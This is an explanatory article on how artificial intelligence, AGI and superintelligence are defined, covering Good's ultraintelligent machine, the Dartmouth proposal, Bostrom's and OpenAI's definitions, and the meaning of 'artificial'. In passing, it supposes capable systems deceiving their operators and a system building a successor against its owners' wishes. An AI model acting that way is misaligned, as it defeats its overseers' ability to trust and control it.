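# How artificial intelligence and superintelligence are defined: artificiality, capability and self-improvement

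## What the three criteria are and where they come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is intelligence in something made rather than born, and the term also names the research field that tries to build it. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both terms have many competing definitions, most of which draw on three criteria. Artificiality requires the thing to be an artefact, a machine or at least not biological. Capability requires it to reach a stated level of cognitive performance or learning ability. Self-improvement requires it to be able to raise its own capability or build a more capable successor. Many definitions use only one or two of these criteria, and some writers think no combination of them gives the terms a clear meaning.

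### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good expressed all three ideas within two sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

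The criterion of artificiality comes from the word "machine". Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", so he had in mind something that might resemble a brain quite closely, but it still had to be an artefact. A person who came to outthink everybody else at everything would meet the rest of the definition but not count.

The capability condition is strict. The machine must perform every intellectual activity far better than any person does. A machine that beats the average person at everything doesn't qualify, and neither does one that beats every living person at everything except, for example, writing comic verse. Outperforming a single genius isn't enough either, because the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. The sentence includes no test for any of this and no figure for how much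 better "far" means.

Good inferred the ability to design better machines from the capability he had stipulated; it was not part of his definition. Later writers sometimes include it in theirs. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) defines ultraintelligence as AI that surpasses all human intelligence and, "crucially, possesses the capacity to improve its own architecture". This differs slightly from Good's idea, because he wrote about machines that design later machines, whereas a system that reworks its own architecture can improve without building a new machine. The self-improvement criterion covers both.

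The idea is somewhat older than the paper. Good gave talks on it in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft that April, according to his own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found a version of the explosion argument in Good's writing from 1959 and a 1951 prediction by Alan Turing that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of artificial superintelligence back to at least Turing and Good.

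### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop. Their application gave the field the name "artificial intelligence". In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy recalled that he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" because a volume of papers he had worked on with Shannon contained so little about making machines behave intelligently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the term to the 1956 conference, but it already appears in the title of the 1955 application.

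In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that researchers could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This conjecture includes both artificiality and capability. The group wanted machines that could handle language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could solve at the time. Self-improvement is also the fifth of their seven research topics. They wrote that a "truly intelligent machine" will probably improve itself, and mentioned that some schemes for achieving this existed, but didn't describe them.

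The proposal has the same elements as Good's two sentences but uses them differently. The capability it describes is reproducing intelligence, and the proposal doesn't require a machine to surpass anyone. Self-improvement is a guess, hedged with "probably", about what true intelligence would bring with it. The whole proposal is a conjecture to guide research, so unlike a definition of the field, it could turn out to be false.

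The typescript ends with something closer to a definition. A mailing list at the back describes the problem as making a machine behave in ways people would have "called intelligent if a human were so behaving", which makes human behaviour the standard. McCarthy and colleagues did not write this in 1955, because the list includes people who took part in or visited the summer project, so somebody compiled it afterwards. In a much later interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy took a broader view, tying intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, "a Martian, or a mechanism" does them. On that view, what a thing can do is separate from what sort of thing it is, so people can agree on its capability while disputing its artificiality.

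### AI, AGI, superintelligence and ASI

Many textbook definitions of AI define the field without specifying how capable its systems must be. *Mark's Fav Definitions of AI* (Maloof, 2015) collects several, including Minsky's definition of the field as making machines do what people consider to require intelligence. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote an influential textbook, sort the field's possible goals into four: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Only the first two involve a comparison with people.

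A system can be called "an AI" without being very capable. A chess program, for example, is a narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which person and which tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a superintelligence that is also an AI.

| Term | Must people have made it? | Level of capability | Must it improve itself? |
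|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Some intelligence, perhaps at one task | No |
| AGI | Yes | About a person's, across most cognitive tasks | No |
| Superintelligence | No | Far above people in virtually all domains | No |
| ASI | Yes | Far above people in virtually all domains | No |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Yes | Far above every person in every intellectual activity | No, though Good inferred that it could |

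Every AGI and every ASI is therefore an AI, but a superintelligence need not be. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which begins with "any intellect" and does not contain the word "machine". ASI is the overlap between AI and superintelligence. Many writers ignore this distinction. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, for example, define superintelligence as a kind of AI, which makes it the same as ASI. They also complain, fairly, that the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

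Whether an ASI is also an AGI depends on how one reads "about as capable as a person". If the phrase means a range, an ASI is above that range and is not an AGI. If it means a minimum, every ASI should also be an AGI, though the wording of the definitions can still exclude some. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane define AGI as able to perform any cognitive task that a human can, and superintelligence as exceeding the best human brains in virtually all domains. Under these definitions, a system that far surpassed people at everything except one cognitive task, which it couldn't do, would be a superintelligence but not an AGI. This is presumably an unintended result of writing "any" in one definition and "virtually all" in the other.

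### What kind of definition is on offer

Philosophers often try to define a word by necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if the word applies only to things that meet it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if the word applies to everything that meets them all. Suppose "fish" is defined as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". If whales are fish, cold blood is not necessary, because whales are warm-blooded. If sea snakes are not fish, the conditions are not sufficient, because sea snakes meet all of them. Most disputes about the three criteria are similarly about whether the word still applies to a system that lacks one of them, such as a brilliant machine that cannot alter itself. Perhaps no list of conditions can settle this for an ordinary word. McCarthy thought that a logic of common sense would have to admit entities that no if-and-only-if definition can capture.

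How strongly a counterexample counts against a definition depends on the definition's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions that describe existing usage from those that stipulate a meaning. Dictionary definitions are descriptive, so they are open to objection when they don't fit how people use a word. The counterexample can be an actual case or a merely possible one. Definitions of superintelligence have to be compared almost entirely on possible cases, because actual cases can't distinguish between the rival definitions as long as nothing qualifies under any of them.

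This sort of objection doesn't work against a stipulation. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are rational by definition, but this doesn't establish whether any exist. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is also a stipulation, so it makes no sense to object that such a machine might be worse than some person at chess.

Müller and Bostrom stipulated a definition so that they could ask experts when machines would reach a certain level. They avoided "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because each term would have associated the questionnaire with certain groups or opinions. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still reported being unable to say what a typical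 human is.

An operational definition names the test or measurement that decides whether the word applies. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, lists it as a separate kind of definition. The famous example is Turing's. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Turing defined thinking "for the purposes of his paper" as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a manner resembling a human being. In the test, a judge questions a woman and a computer, each in a sealed room, and the computer passes if the judge can do no better than chance at telling which is which. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell gave another operational definition, which measures intelligence by tests such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects his answer with ANALOGY, a 1960s program that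 solved the geometric analogy puzzles found in many such tests. Unlike most other kinds of definition, an operational definition settles whether the word applies. But a program built for one kind of puzzle can score well on it and have no other ability, and hardly anyone would call the program intelligent for that.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a further option, explication, which replaces a loose concept with a sharper one for some theoretical purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, systematic treatments usually start with his 1950 account, although J. H. Lambert had assembled several of the components more than 170 years earlier. Carnap's example was "fish". Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, explains that the everyday word works well for fishmongers, but biologists replaced it with a technical concept, *piscis*, which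 leaves out whales. Carnap judged a replacement by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness (how many laws or generalisations one can state with it) and, when candidates otherwise do about equally well, its simplicity. Each is a matter of degree, and because the starting concept is inexact, it can have several adequate replacements and no uniquely correct one.

A formal measure of intelligence is best read as an explication, meaning a precise concept proposed to replace a vaguer everyday one. If it classifies a few cases differently from ordinary speech, that is a drawback, but it does not refute the measure. Whoever proposes the measure must still show that the new concept is useful and close enough to the old one to deserve the name.

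### Vague words and words without a stable meaning

Critics often call "AGI" or "superintelligence" vague, by which they may mean either of two quite different things. The first is ordinary vagueness, like that of the word "youth". There is no precise age at which youth ends, but everyone agrees that a child of twelve is young and a man of seventy is not. Skillful Reasoning's *Definitions and Conceptual Analysis* recommends a precising definition for such words, which here means fixing an age. Brun denies that a definition can be half report and half stipulation in this way, and would treat the task as re-engineering. On either account, someone sets a cutoff and the discussion can continue.

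Setting a precise boundary does not help when a word has no stable meaning, because speakers then disagree about the central cases too, or mean different things from one sentence to the next. Sometimes the word is ambiguous, and one can pick a meaning. Carnap made this the first step of an explication, before making the concept more precise. Müller and Bostrom later found both vagueness and ambiguity in their own definition. They had not specified what they meant by "most", so the threshold could be 51 percent of professions or 95 percent. They also had not settled whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do, an ambiguity that choosing a threshold would not resolve.

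A worse possibility is that "far more intelligent than a human", unlike "youth", has no good meaning to choose. Müller and Bostrom wrote that it is not clear what intelligence is, or whether it can be compared as more or less along a single dimension. If it cannot, calling a machine far more intelligent than a human is like calling one city further along than another without saying along what.

### What depends on the choice

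A claim that AGI has arrived may be right if the standard is a typical worker in most professions but wrong if it is every cognitive task that a human can perform. Forecasts also depend on the definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane collected AGI forecasts from prominent figures in 2024 and 2025, ranging from 2026–2027 for Dario Amodei of Anthropic to 2040 or later for Yann LeCun. They suggest that the spread likely reflects a lack of consensus about the definition. That is plausible, but the forecasters also disagree about how fast the technology will improve, and the dates alone don't show how much each disagreement contributes to the spread.

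A clear definition matters more in law. If a statute imposes a duty on anyone who builds a superintelligence, developers need to know beforehand whether the duty applies to them, and courts have to decide borderline cases one way or the other.

An argument can also depend on a definition in one of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Anselm's proof of the existence of God as the classic case, since its key step is the definition of "God". In arguments about superintelligence, the usual danger is that the word changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. Müller and Bostrom report in their abstract that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. But the 170 people who answered the questionnaire, out of 549 invited, were asked about machine intelligence that greatly surpasses "every human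 in most professions". The median respondent gave that a 75 percent chance within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Bostrom's definition, in the introduction to the same paper, is broader because it covers virtually all domains of interest, many of which are not professions. An argument that uses the 75 percent estimate as a premise about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense therefore relies on the answer to a different question.

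## What "artificial" means in artificial intelligence

"Artificial" has three relevant senses. It can describe a thing's origin, meaning that people made it on purpose. It can describe its substrate, meaning that it consists of nonliving material, as in a machine, rather than living tissue. Or it can mean that the thing is an imitation, which resembles the real thing without being one. A plastic rose is artificial in all three senses. With AI, the senses have to be kept separate because people disagree about whether a machine's intelligence is real.

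### Artificial light and artificial flowers

In 1988 the philosopher Robert Sokolowski compared artificial light with artificial flowers to show two kinds of artificiality. People make both, but artificial light is real light that illuminates a room, while artificial flowers are only paper that looks like flowers. A car can have both kinds. Its motion is artificial but real, while its artificial wood panelling only looks like wood, and burns and smells like plastic.

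Sokolowski thought that critics of AI use "artificial" as in artificial flowers, which only look like flowers, while supporters use it as in artificial light, which is real light. Anyone can see that aeroplanes really fly, but thinking is harder to see. He thought a calculator, though it does remarkable things, would have to fool people before they credited it with an intelligence of its own. He also didn't think Turing's test was enough by itself, because a judge who sees only a machine's answers on a screen can't rule out that its intelligence is like paper flowers that look real from only one angle.

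He wanted an account of thinking to go with the test, and he looked to writing for one. People can read a neon "Hotel" sign and act on it even after whoever put it up has gone home. He concluded that if AI transforms writing as writing transformed speech, it is more like artificial light. I don't think this follows so easily, because the sign conveys its owner's thought and has none of its own. A sceptic could accept that AI descends from writing and still argue that it, too, conveys people's thoughts without having any of its own.

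Some philosophers would rather replace the word "artificial". John Haugeland preferred "synthetic", which suits the goal he ascribed to the field, "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, explains the difference with diamonds. A synthetic diamond is made in a laboratory or factory but has the physical and chemical properties of a diamond. A magazine article, *artificial intelligence simulation not synthesis*, illustrates the opposite, sceptical view with simulated diamonds, which have some but not all of a diamond's qualities. The article grants that creating intelligence artificially isn't intrinsically impossible, but suggests that it may be about as feasible as a manned mission to the surface of the sun.

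Diamonds are easier to identify than intelligence, though. A chemist can test a stone without knowing where it came from, and everyone accepts that its composition determines whether it is a diamond. Intelligence has no agreed test of this kind.

The best argument for the imitation sense is that the field has so often aimed at likeness. The Dartmouth proposal was about making machines simulate intelligence, and a machine passes Turing's test by resembling a person. If builders select systems for seeming intelligent, it is reasonable to suspect that some of them only seem intelligent. But imitating some activities means actually doing them. Rapaport points out that a computer that writes music in the style of Bach really writes music, whether or not the music is any good or sounds like Bach, and that a computer running arithmetic algorithms really does arithmetic. Critics therefore have to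 argue the charge of imitation one activity at a time. Imitation should not be part of the definition, because "artificial intelligence is not intelligence" would then be true by stipulation.

### Made by people

Sokolowski's light and flowers are both artificial by origin, and definitions of AI, AGI and ASI need this sense of the word. It leaves open what a system is made of and whether its intelligence is genuine, so people who disagree about those questions can still agree about which systems they are discussing.

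Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, described what makes something artificial in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He wrote that people synthesise artificial things, though usually without full forethought. These things may imitate the appearance of natural things while lacking some of their reality. People can characterise them by their functions and goals, and discuss them, especially while designing them, in terms of how they ought to be as well as how they are. Simon's description includes both origin and imitation, but he says only that artificial things *may* imitate.

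He also treated an artefact as a meeting point between its inner environment (its own material and organisation) and the outer environment in which it works. A sundial, for example, tells the time in a sunny climate but is useless in an Arctic winter. Quite different mechanisms can serve the same purpose in the same surroundings, so this account does not tie artificiality to a particular material.

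Children are a difficult case for the origin sense, because people make them, often deliberately. Turing wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner" from the machines he was asking about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also excludes people who were conceived through in vitro fertilisation or who develop outside a womb, and summarises the requirement as "made, not grown". Breeding raises a similar problem. Simon called maize and cattle artefacts of human ingenuity. By that standard, a sheepdog, bred partly for its ability to learn, is an artefact with some intelligence, but hardly anyone would call it an AI.

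### Machines as opposed to living tissue

One obvious explanation for why a sheepdog isn't AI is that it is alive. If AI has to be a machine, neither the child nor the sheepdog qualifies. The substrate sense is also practical, because an inspector can find out what a system is made of without knowing its history.

It is hard to say what a machine is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people are animals, and animals are machines, as scientific biology supposes, then people are machines too. It therefore uses "machine" to mean only artificial machines. That is fine as an abbreviation, but it can't help define "artificial" because it already uses the word.

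Defining "artificial" as "not made of living tissue" misclassifies some cases. Rapaport quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Jack Copeland in which extraterrestrials impress everyone with their mathematics and poetry, then turn out to contain only a mixture of gases. Copeland's point is that mammalian brains may not be the only things that can think, but his example also works against this definition. The extraterrestrials contain no living tissue, yet it would be odd to call them artificial, because nobody built them. The definition has the opposite problem with living neural tissue that people grow in order to compute with it, which would not count as artificial even though people made it.

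An article in The Conversation about regulating AI suggests that "artificial" could mean "not occurring in nature or not occurring in the same form in nature". The second half is meant to cover modified biological material. This definition doesn't depend on a thing's maker or material, so a regulator wouldn't have to investigate either. Unfortunately, it also seems to count sheepdogs as artificial, since wolves occur in nature but not in the form of sheepdogs.

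### Wang and Rapaport

Perhaps a definition of AI doesn't need to define "artificial". In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) judged working definitions by four criteria that closely match Carnap's for an explication, and proposed defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An animal, person or computer that has to act without knowing everything relevant, and without unlimited time to think, can meet this definition, but a traditional program that follows a predetermined procedure does not.

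Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, replies that Wang defined intelligence rather than AI. He quotes Wang's remark that how to interpret the "A" "is not a big issue" and calls this a mistake, because artificiality has mattered a great deal in philosophy. His example is John Searle's argument from biology, which he summarises as concluding that an AI is not intelligent because it is artificial.

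Searle held that minds depend on the causal powers of brains, and that running a program isn't enough to reproduce those powers. But he allowed that a man-made machine could think if it did reproduce them. He therefore objected to computation as a source of minds, not to artefacts as such, so I think the example supports Rapaport's complaint only if "artificial" already means "computational".

Rapaport does read it that way. Wang holds that intelligence works differently from computation, and Rapaport asks what would then make AI artificial. If "artificial" refers to a system's origin, AI is artificial because somebody built it. Wang could have made his paper clearer by saying so in a sentence, without changing his definition of intelligence.

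Rapaport proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that tries to understand cognition, human or otherwise, in computational terms. Cognition here includes belief, emotion, language, learning, perception and planning, and the field's main question is how much of it is computable. A process counts as computable if some algorithm gives the same outputs for the same inputs, even if the natural process works differently, so a computer need not think as people do.

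Wang objected that the items on the list are themselves vague, and that studying them separately would fragment the field. Rapaport answered that making each item precise is part of the work, and that separate modules with a central coordinating system might be enough, without a single master algorithm.

This name has an advantage for a research field, because computability is a mathematical notion and "artificial" is ambiguous. It is less useful for deciding which systems are artificial, since a computational theory of human memory would belong to the field although human memory isn't artificial. Rapaport's 2022 draft acknowledges a wider sense of "artificial", meaning "manufactured", which could include analogue, quantum or DNA computing, as well as people and computers working together. He resists this sense partly because a system that relies on enough chemistry starts to look like natural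 cognition. People have always been able to create natural cognitive agents by having children, and doing so has never by itself explained how cognition works. That is a good reason for a scientist to prefer computational methods, but it doesn't establish whether a system that uses other methods is an artefact.

### Defined by what it is not

Dekeyser and Whitehead, in *What is artificial about artificial intelligence?*, complain that writers on AI have mostly left "artificial" undefined, and that those who do define it say only that it means neither natural nor human. *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019) observes that the idea of artificial intelligence implies an intelligence that is natural, or at least not artificial.

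Dekeyser and Whitehead think this contrast assumes a clean division between people and their technology. Following the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, they argue that there is no such division, because intelligence always appears through language, writing, libraries and other media. In this sense, they write, "all intelligence is artificial". They also worry that the word makes AI seem non-human, and so free of human failings, and that it hides how far people make and remake these systems, which encourages the idea that regulating them is futile. They would prefer "augmented intelligence" rather than a return to Turing's "machine intelligence", which they think keeps the same division.

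They are right that "non-human" is a poor definition of "artificial", since it would make an octopus an artificial intelligence. But they begin their own paper by defining "artificial" as made by humans rather than nature, a definition they describe as uncontroversial so far. The argument from Stiegler doesn't undermine it, because needing a tool doesn't make someone manufactured, any more than needing a violin to play makes a violinist manufactured. If all intelligence were artificial, people would need another word to distinguish a chatbot from the person typing to it. The worry about regulation seems to me the stronger point, and it is a reason to keep defining "artificial" by origin, since that definition draws attention to the makers.

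In *The naturalness of artificial intelligence from the evolutionary perspective*, Havlík (2018) also challenges the distinction between natural and artificial intelligence. He argues that, from a non-anthropocentric evolutionary viewpoint, both belong to one process of creating intelligence. He may be right, but the distinction can still be useful, just as florists need to tell plastic roses from real ones even though plastic roses are also products of an evolved species.

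### Whether a trained system is an artefact

In 1976 Allen Newell and Simon described machines and programs as "artifacts that have been designed, both hardware and software", which people can open up and look inside. Rapaport contrasts these with current machine-learning programs, which he calls partly "self" designed and which are often opaque even to the people who built them.

To make a neural network, engineers choose an arrangement of simple connected units, a body of training data and a measure of error. A training algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the connections, a little at a time, to reduce the error. A large network can have billions of these strengths. Nobody chooses them individually, and the engineers may not be able to explain why they work.

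Few people think an artefact has to be designed in detail. Bread is not a natural object, even though the baker doesn't decide where the bubbles go. Simon's remark about forethought also allows for artefacts that are not designed in detail. If detailed design were necessary, most of the systems that people now call AI would not be AI.

Relaxing the requirement again raises the problem of children, whom parents also produce without designing. I think the best answer is to distinguish the cases by who devised the process. Engineers devised the training algorithm and the measure of error, whereas parents start a process of development that evolution produced. A fertility clinic changes how that process starts but not much of what follows. Sheepdogs are somewhere in between, since breeders choose the parents and leave the rest to biology. So artificiality comes in degrees, with unclear cases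 in the middle. The word "youth" is vague in the same ordinary way, and this vagueness is acceptable in a definition.

Havlík reports a suggestion by Jan Romportl that natural things are those that language can't capture, while language fully determines the essence of artificial things. An opaque neural network would then be at least partly natural, and would become more artificial as researchers learned to explain it. Havlík rejects the suggestion because it depends on what language can describe, which changes over time. I agree with him, because understanding a network doesn't change its history.

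Training also bears on an old objection that "artificial intelligence" is an oxymoron. Havlík quotes the philosopher Ron Chrisley's statement of the objection, which says that intelligence requires autonomy, but any purpose in an artefact derives from our design and so isn't its own. Havlík thinks Daniel Dennett has already answered this by showing that a mind can be autonomous even though its purposes are derived. Training weakens the objection somewhat further, because designers decide less of what a trained system does. A defender could reply that the system's purposes then come from its training data, much of which people wrote. That may be true, but people also get many of their purposes from what others say and write.

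### Systems that other AI systems build

Humans still engineer trained networks, but they may do less and less of the work. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI systems are already helping to make better training data for later models. Their examples of work done by AI include optimising production chip circuits and translating the 500,000-line Bun codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

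If "made by people" means made directly by people, then an AI system built entirely by another AI system isn't artificial. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be an AI, but the better machines it designed would not. I can't think of anyone who would want such a definition.

It is more natural to count indirect making as making. People made the first system, which made the second, so people made both, just as they make cars that robots assemble. But this weakens the condition that the system was made "on purpose". After enough generations, people may not have intended the latest machine or foreseen what it would be like, and a system might even build a successor against its owners' wishes. The definition can then require only that people deliberately made the first system.

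A broader definition would accept any maker, not only people. A robot built by extraterrestrials would then be an AI, which seems right. But Rapaport mentions birds' nests and beehives, which animals make but people count as part of nature. The broader definition would make these artefacts too, which departs from the usual meaning of the word. This is harmless for defining AI, because a nest isn't intelligent. Either definition works here, since people made every existing AI system, directly or indirectly.

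### What being digital contributes

Arguments about superintelligence often rely on things that AI systems can do and brains cannot. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages. AI systems can take in and produce information very fast, speed up their internal processing, and hold far more in working memory. They can also move between computers, copy themselves exactly, including their memories, and share what they learn at high bandwidth. Copying also makes it possible to back up a system, pause it and resume it later.

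The explanation of these advantages begins with "we know its full algorithmic description, that is, its code". For a trained network, "know" can only mean that engineers have the billions of connection strengths. They can copy these without understanding what any of them does.

The state of a digital system is a finite string of discrete symbols, which a computer can read exactly and write elsewhere. Writing the string into a second computer copies the system, storing it for later pauses the system, and writing it into a new computer while deleting the original moves the system. An analogue machine holds information in continuous quantities such as voltages, which can never be measured exactly, so every copy differs a little from the original.

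People can build analogue machines too, so these machines help to separate the effects of being digital from those of being man-made.

| Advantage | What it depends on | Would a man-made analogue machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Fast hardware | Possibly |
| Fast internal processing | Fast or parallel hardware | Possibly |
| Large working memory and memorisation | Large, reliable storage | In part |
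| Moving between computers | A program that any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run | No |
| Exact copying, backup and pausing | Discrete states that a computer can read and write | No, except perhaps for some kinds of pause |
| Sharing experience at high bandwidth | Stored records, and similar copies that can pool what they learn | In part |

The opposite case is a digital mind that nobody made. Suppose a program identical to an existing AI came about by accident. It would have every advantage in the table when it ran on the same hardware, so those advantages don't come from having a human maker. The same is true of a brain emulation, whether or not it counts as artificial.

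A system's speed depends on its hardware. A digital computer made of brass gearwheels would allow exact copying but would run extremely slowly, while an analogue chip can be fast. Being digital helps with speed mainly by making it easy to move a system to faster hardware when somebody builds it.

Biology fits the same pattern. Nobody designed DNA, but it is a discrete code with four chemical letters, and cells copy it with very few errors. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI's source code to DNA and its memory state to the experiences of a lifetime. Animals pass on copies of their DNA but cannot copy their experiences in the same way, because a brain doesn't store them in a form that can be read symbol by symbol.

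The disadvantages Genewein and colleagues mention also come from being digital. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. They cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models and abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A digital system with high-bandwidth communication might never need to form them. Genewein and colleagues think that training on human data helps to some extent, but they are unsure whether it is enough. Sharing experience also has limits, because a record of what another system saw and did can be insufficient for learning how to make decisions.

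Genewein and colleagues introduce these features as characteristics of "artificial intelligence" but label their table, more accurately, as a comparison of digital with biological intelligence. The difference between "artificial" and "digital" hardly matters while almost all AI runs on digital computers, but it matters in an argument meant to cover every possible ASI. The premise that an ASI could run a million copies of itself, for example, needs the word "digital", because a man-made analogue superintelligence would also be an ASI but might be unable to copy itself.

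Origin matters for other arguments, especially those about responsibility. If people are building something, others can ask them to stop or hold them liable for what it does. This requires a builder, whatever the thing is made of, so a rule about building superintelligence can work without the word "artificial". A US order of 2026 drops the word.

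## Capability measured against people

Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence set the required level of capability by comparing a system with people. The term "artificial general intelligence" has involved this comparison since its first use. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can do work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. His definition is less demanding, since it covers any machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, whatever its complexity or speed.

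### The case for a human yardstick

People are the only example of broad intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, so researchers can learn what such intelligence includes by studying people instead of deciding from first principles what a mind should be able to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" and takes its list of abilities from psychologists' research on them. Some researchers, including Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), deny that human intelligence is general.

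Even if they are right, the comparison has practical uses. An employer thinking of replacing a bookkeeper with a program wants to know whether it keeps the books as well as the bookkeeper does, and they couldn't learn that from a score on an abstract scale of intelligence. Many of the dangers also depend on how systems compare with people. One worry is that very capable systems might deceive their operators, and whether they succeed depends on how good they are at deceiving compared with how good the operators are at noticing.

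Measuring a machine against people also doesn't require it to work as they do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that a definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking. Engineers similarly rated steam engines in horsepower, although the engines didn't work like horses.

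### Bostrom's two definitions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a machine that is brilliant only at mathematics doesn't qualify. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a message posted that August, uses "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter than". This is a small improvement, because performance is easier to observe than smartness.

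Under the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect qualifies if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This replaces "the best human brains" in his earlier definition with "humans". Read literally, "humans" could mean average humans, so a system could qualify by greatly exceeding the average person in every field while still losing to the best specialist in each. Bostrom probably didn't mean to lower the standard, but the wording allows that reading. The new definition also adds "domains of interest", which allows people to ignore pointless skills but doesn't settle whose interest counts.

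### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*).

Morris and colleagues like that economic value offers a possible measure, but they object that some activities that draw on intelligence, such as making art or understanding other people's feelings, have no clear price. Part of the value of these activities appears indirectly, when a novel sells or a tactful chief executive keeps a company together, but perhaps not all of it. The researchers also think the definition implies that somebody has to deploy the system before it counts. If a law forbade a machine to practise medicine, for example, the machine would produce no economic value as a doctor however good it was.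 They would rather define AGI by what a system could do.

The words "highly autonomous" add a condition that has little to do with ability. A system that outperformed everyone but waited for approval before each step would arguably not meet that condition. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, because the owners of a very capable system may choose to keep it under close control.

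"Work" is unclear too, since much valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, because it shut down its robotics division in 2021. If physical work does count, a system without a body would have to outperform people at jobs such as plumbing, or make up for them with other kinds of work.

As machines improve, using prices also shifts the definition toward whatever they still do badly. Once a machine can translate documents almost for free, translation is worth little and makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. Fixing the shares as of a particular date would prevent this, but the Charter's sentence includes no date.

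Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have become less attached to a sharp threshold. In a 2024 interview he said that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". OpenAI has set a higher standard for ASI, which it has described as more intelligent than all humans put together, according to Fortune (2024). That could mean better than the best person at each task, or better than everyone working together. The second standard is much higher than the first for building a particle accelerator, but hardly higher for writing a sonnet.

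### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A narrow system has a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills.

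| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
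| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; such a system would be an ASI |

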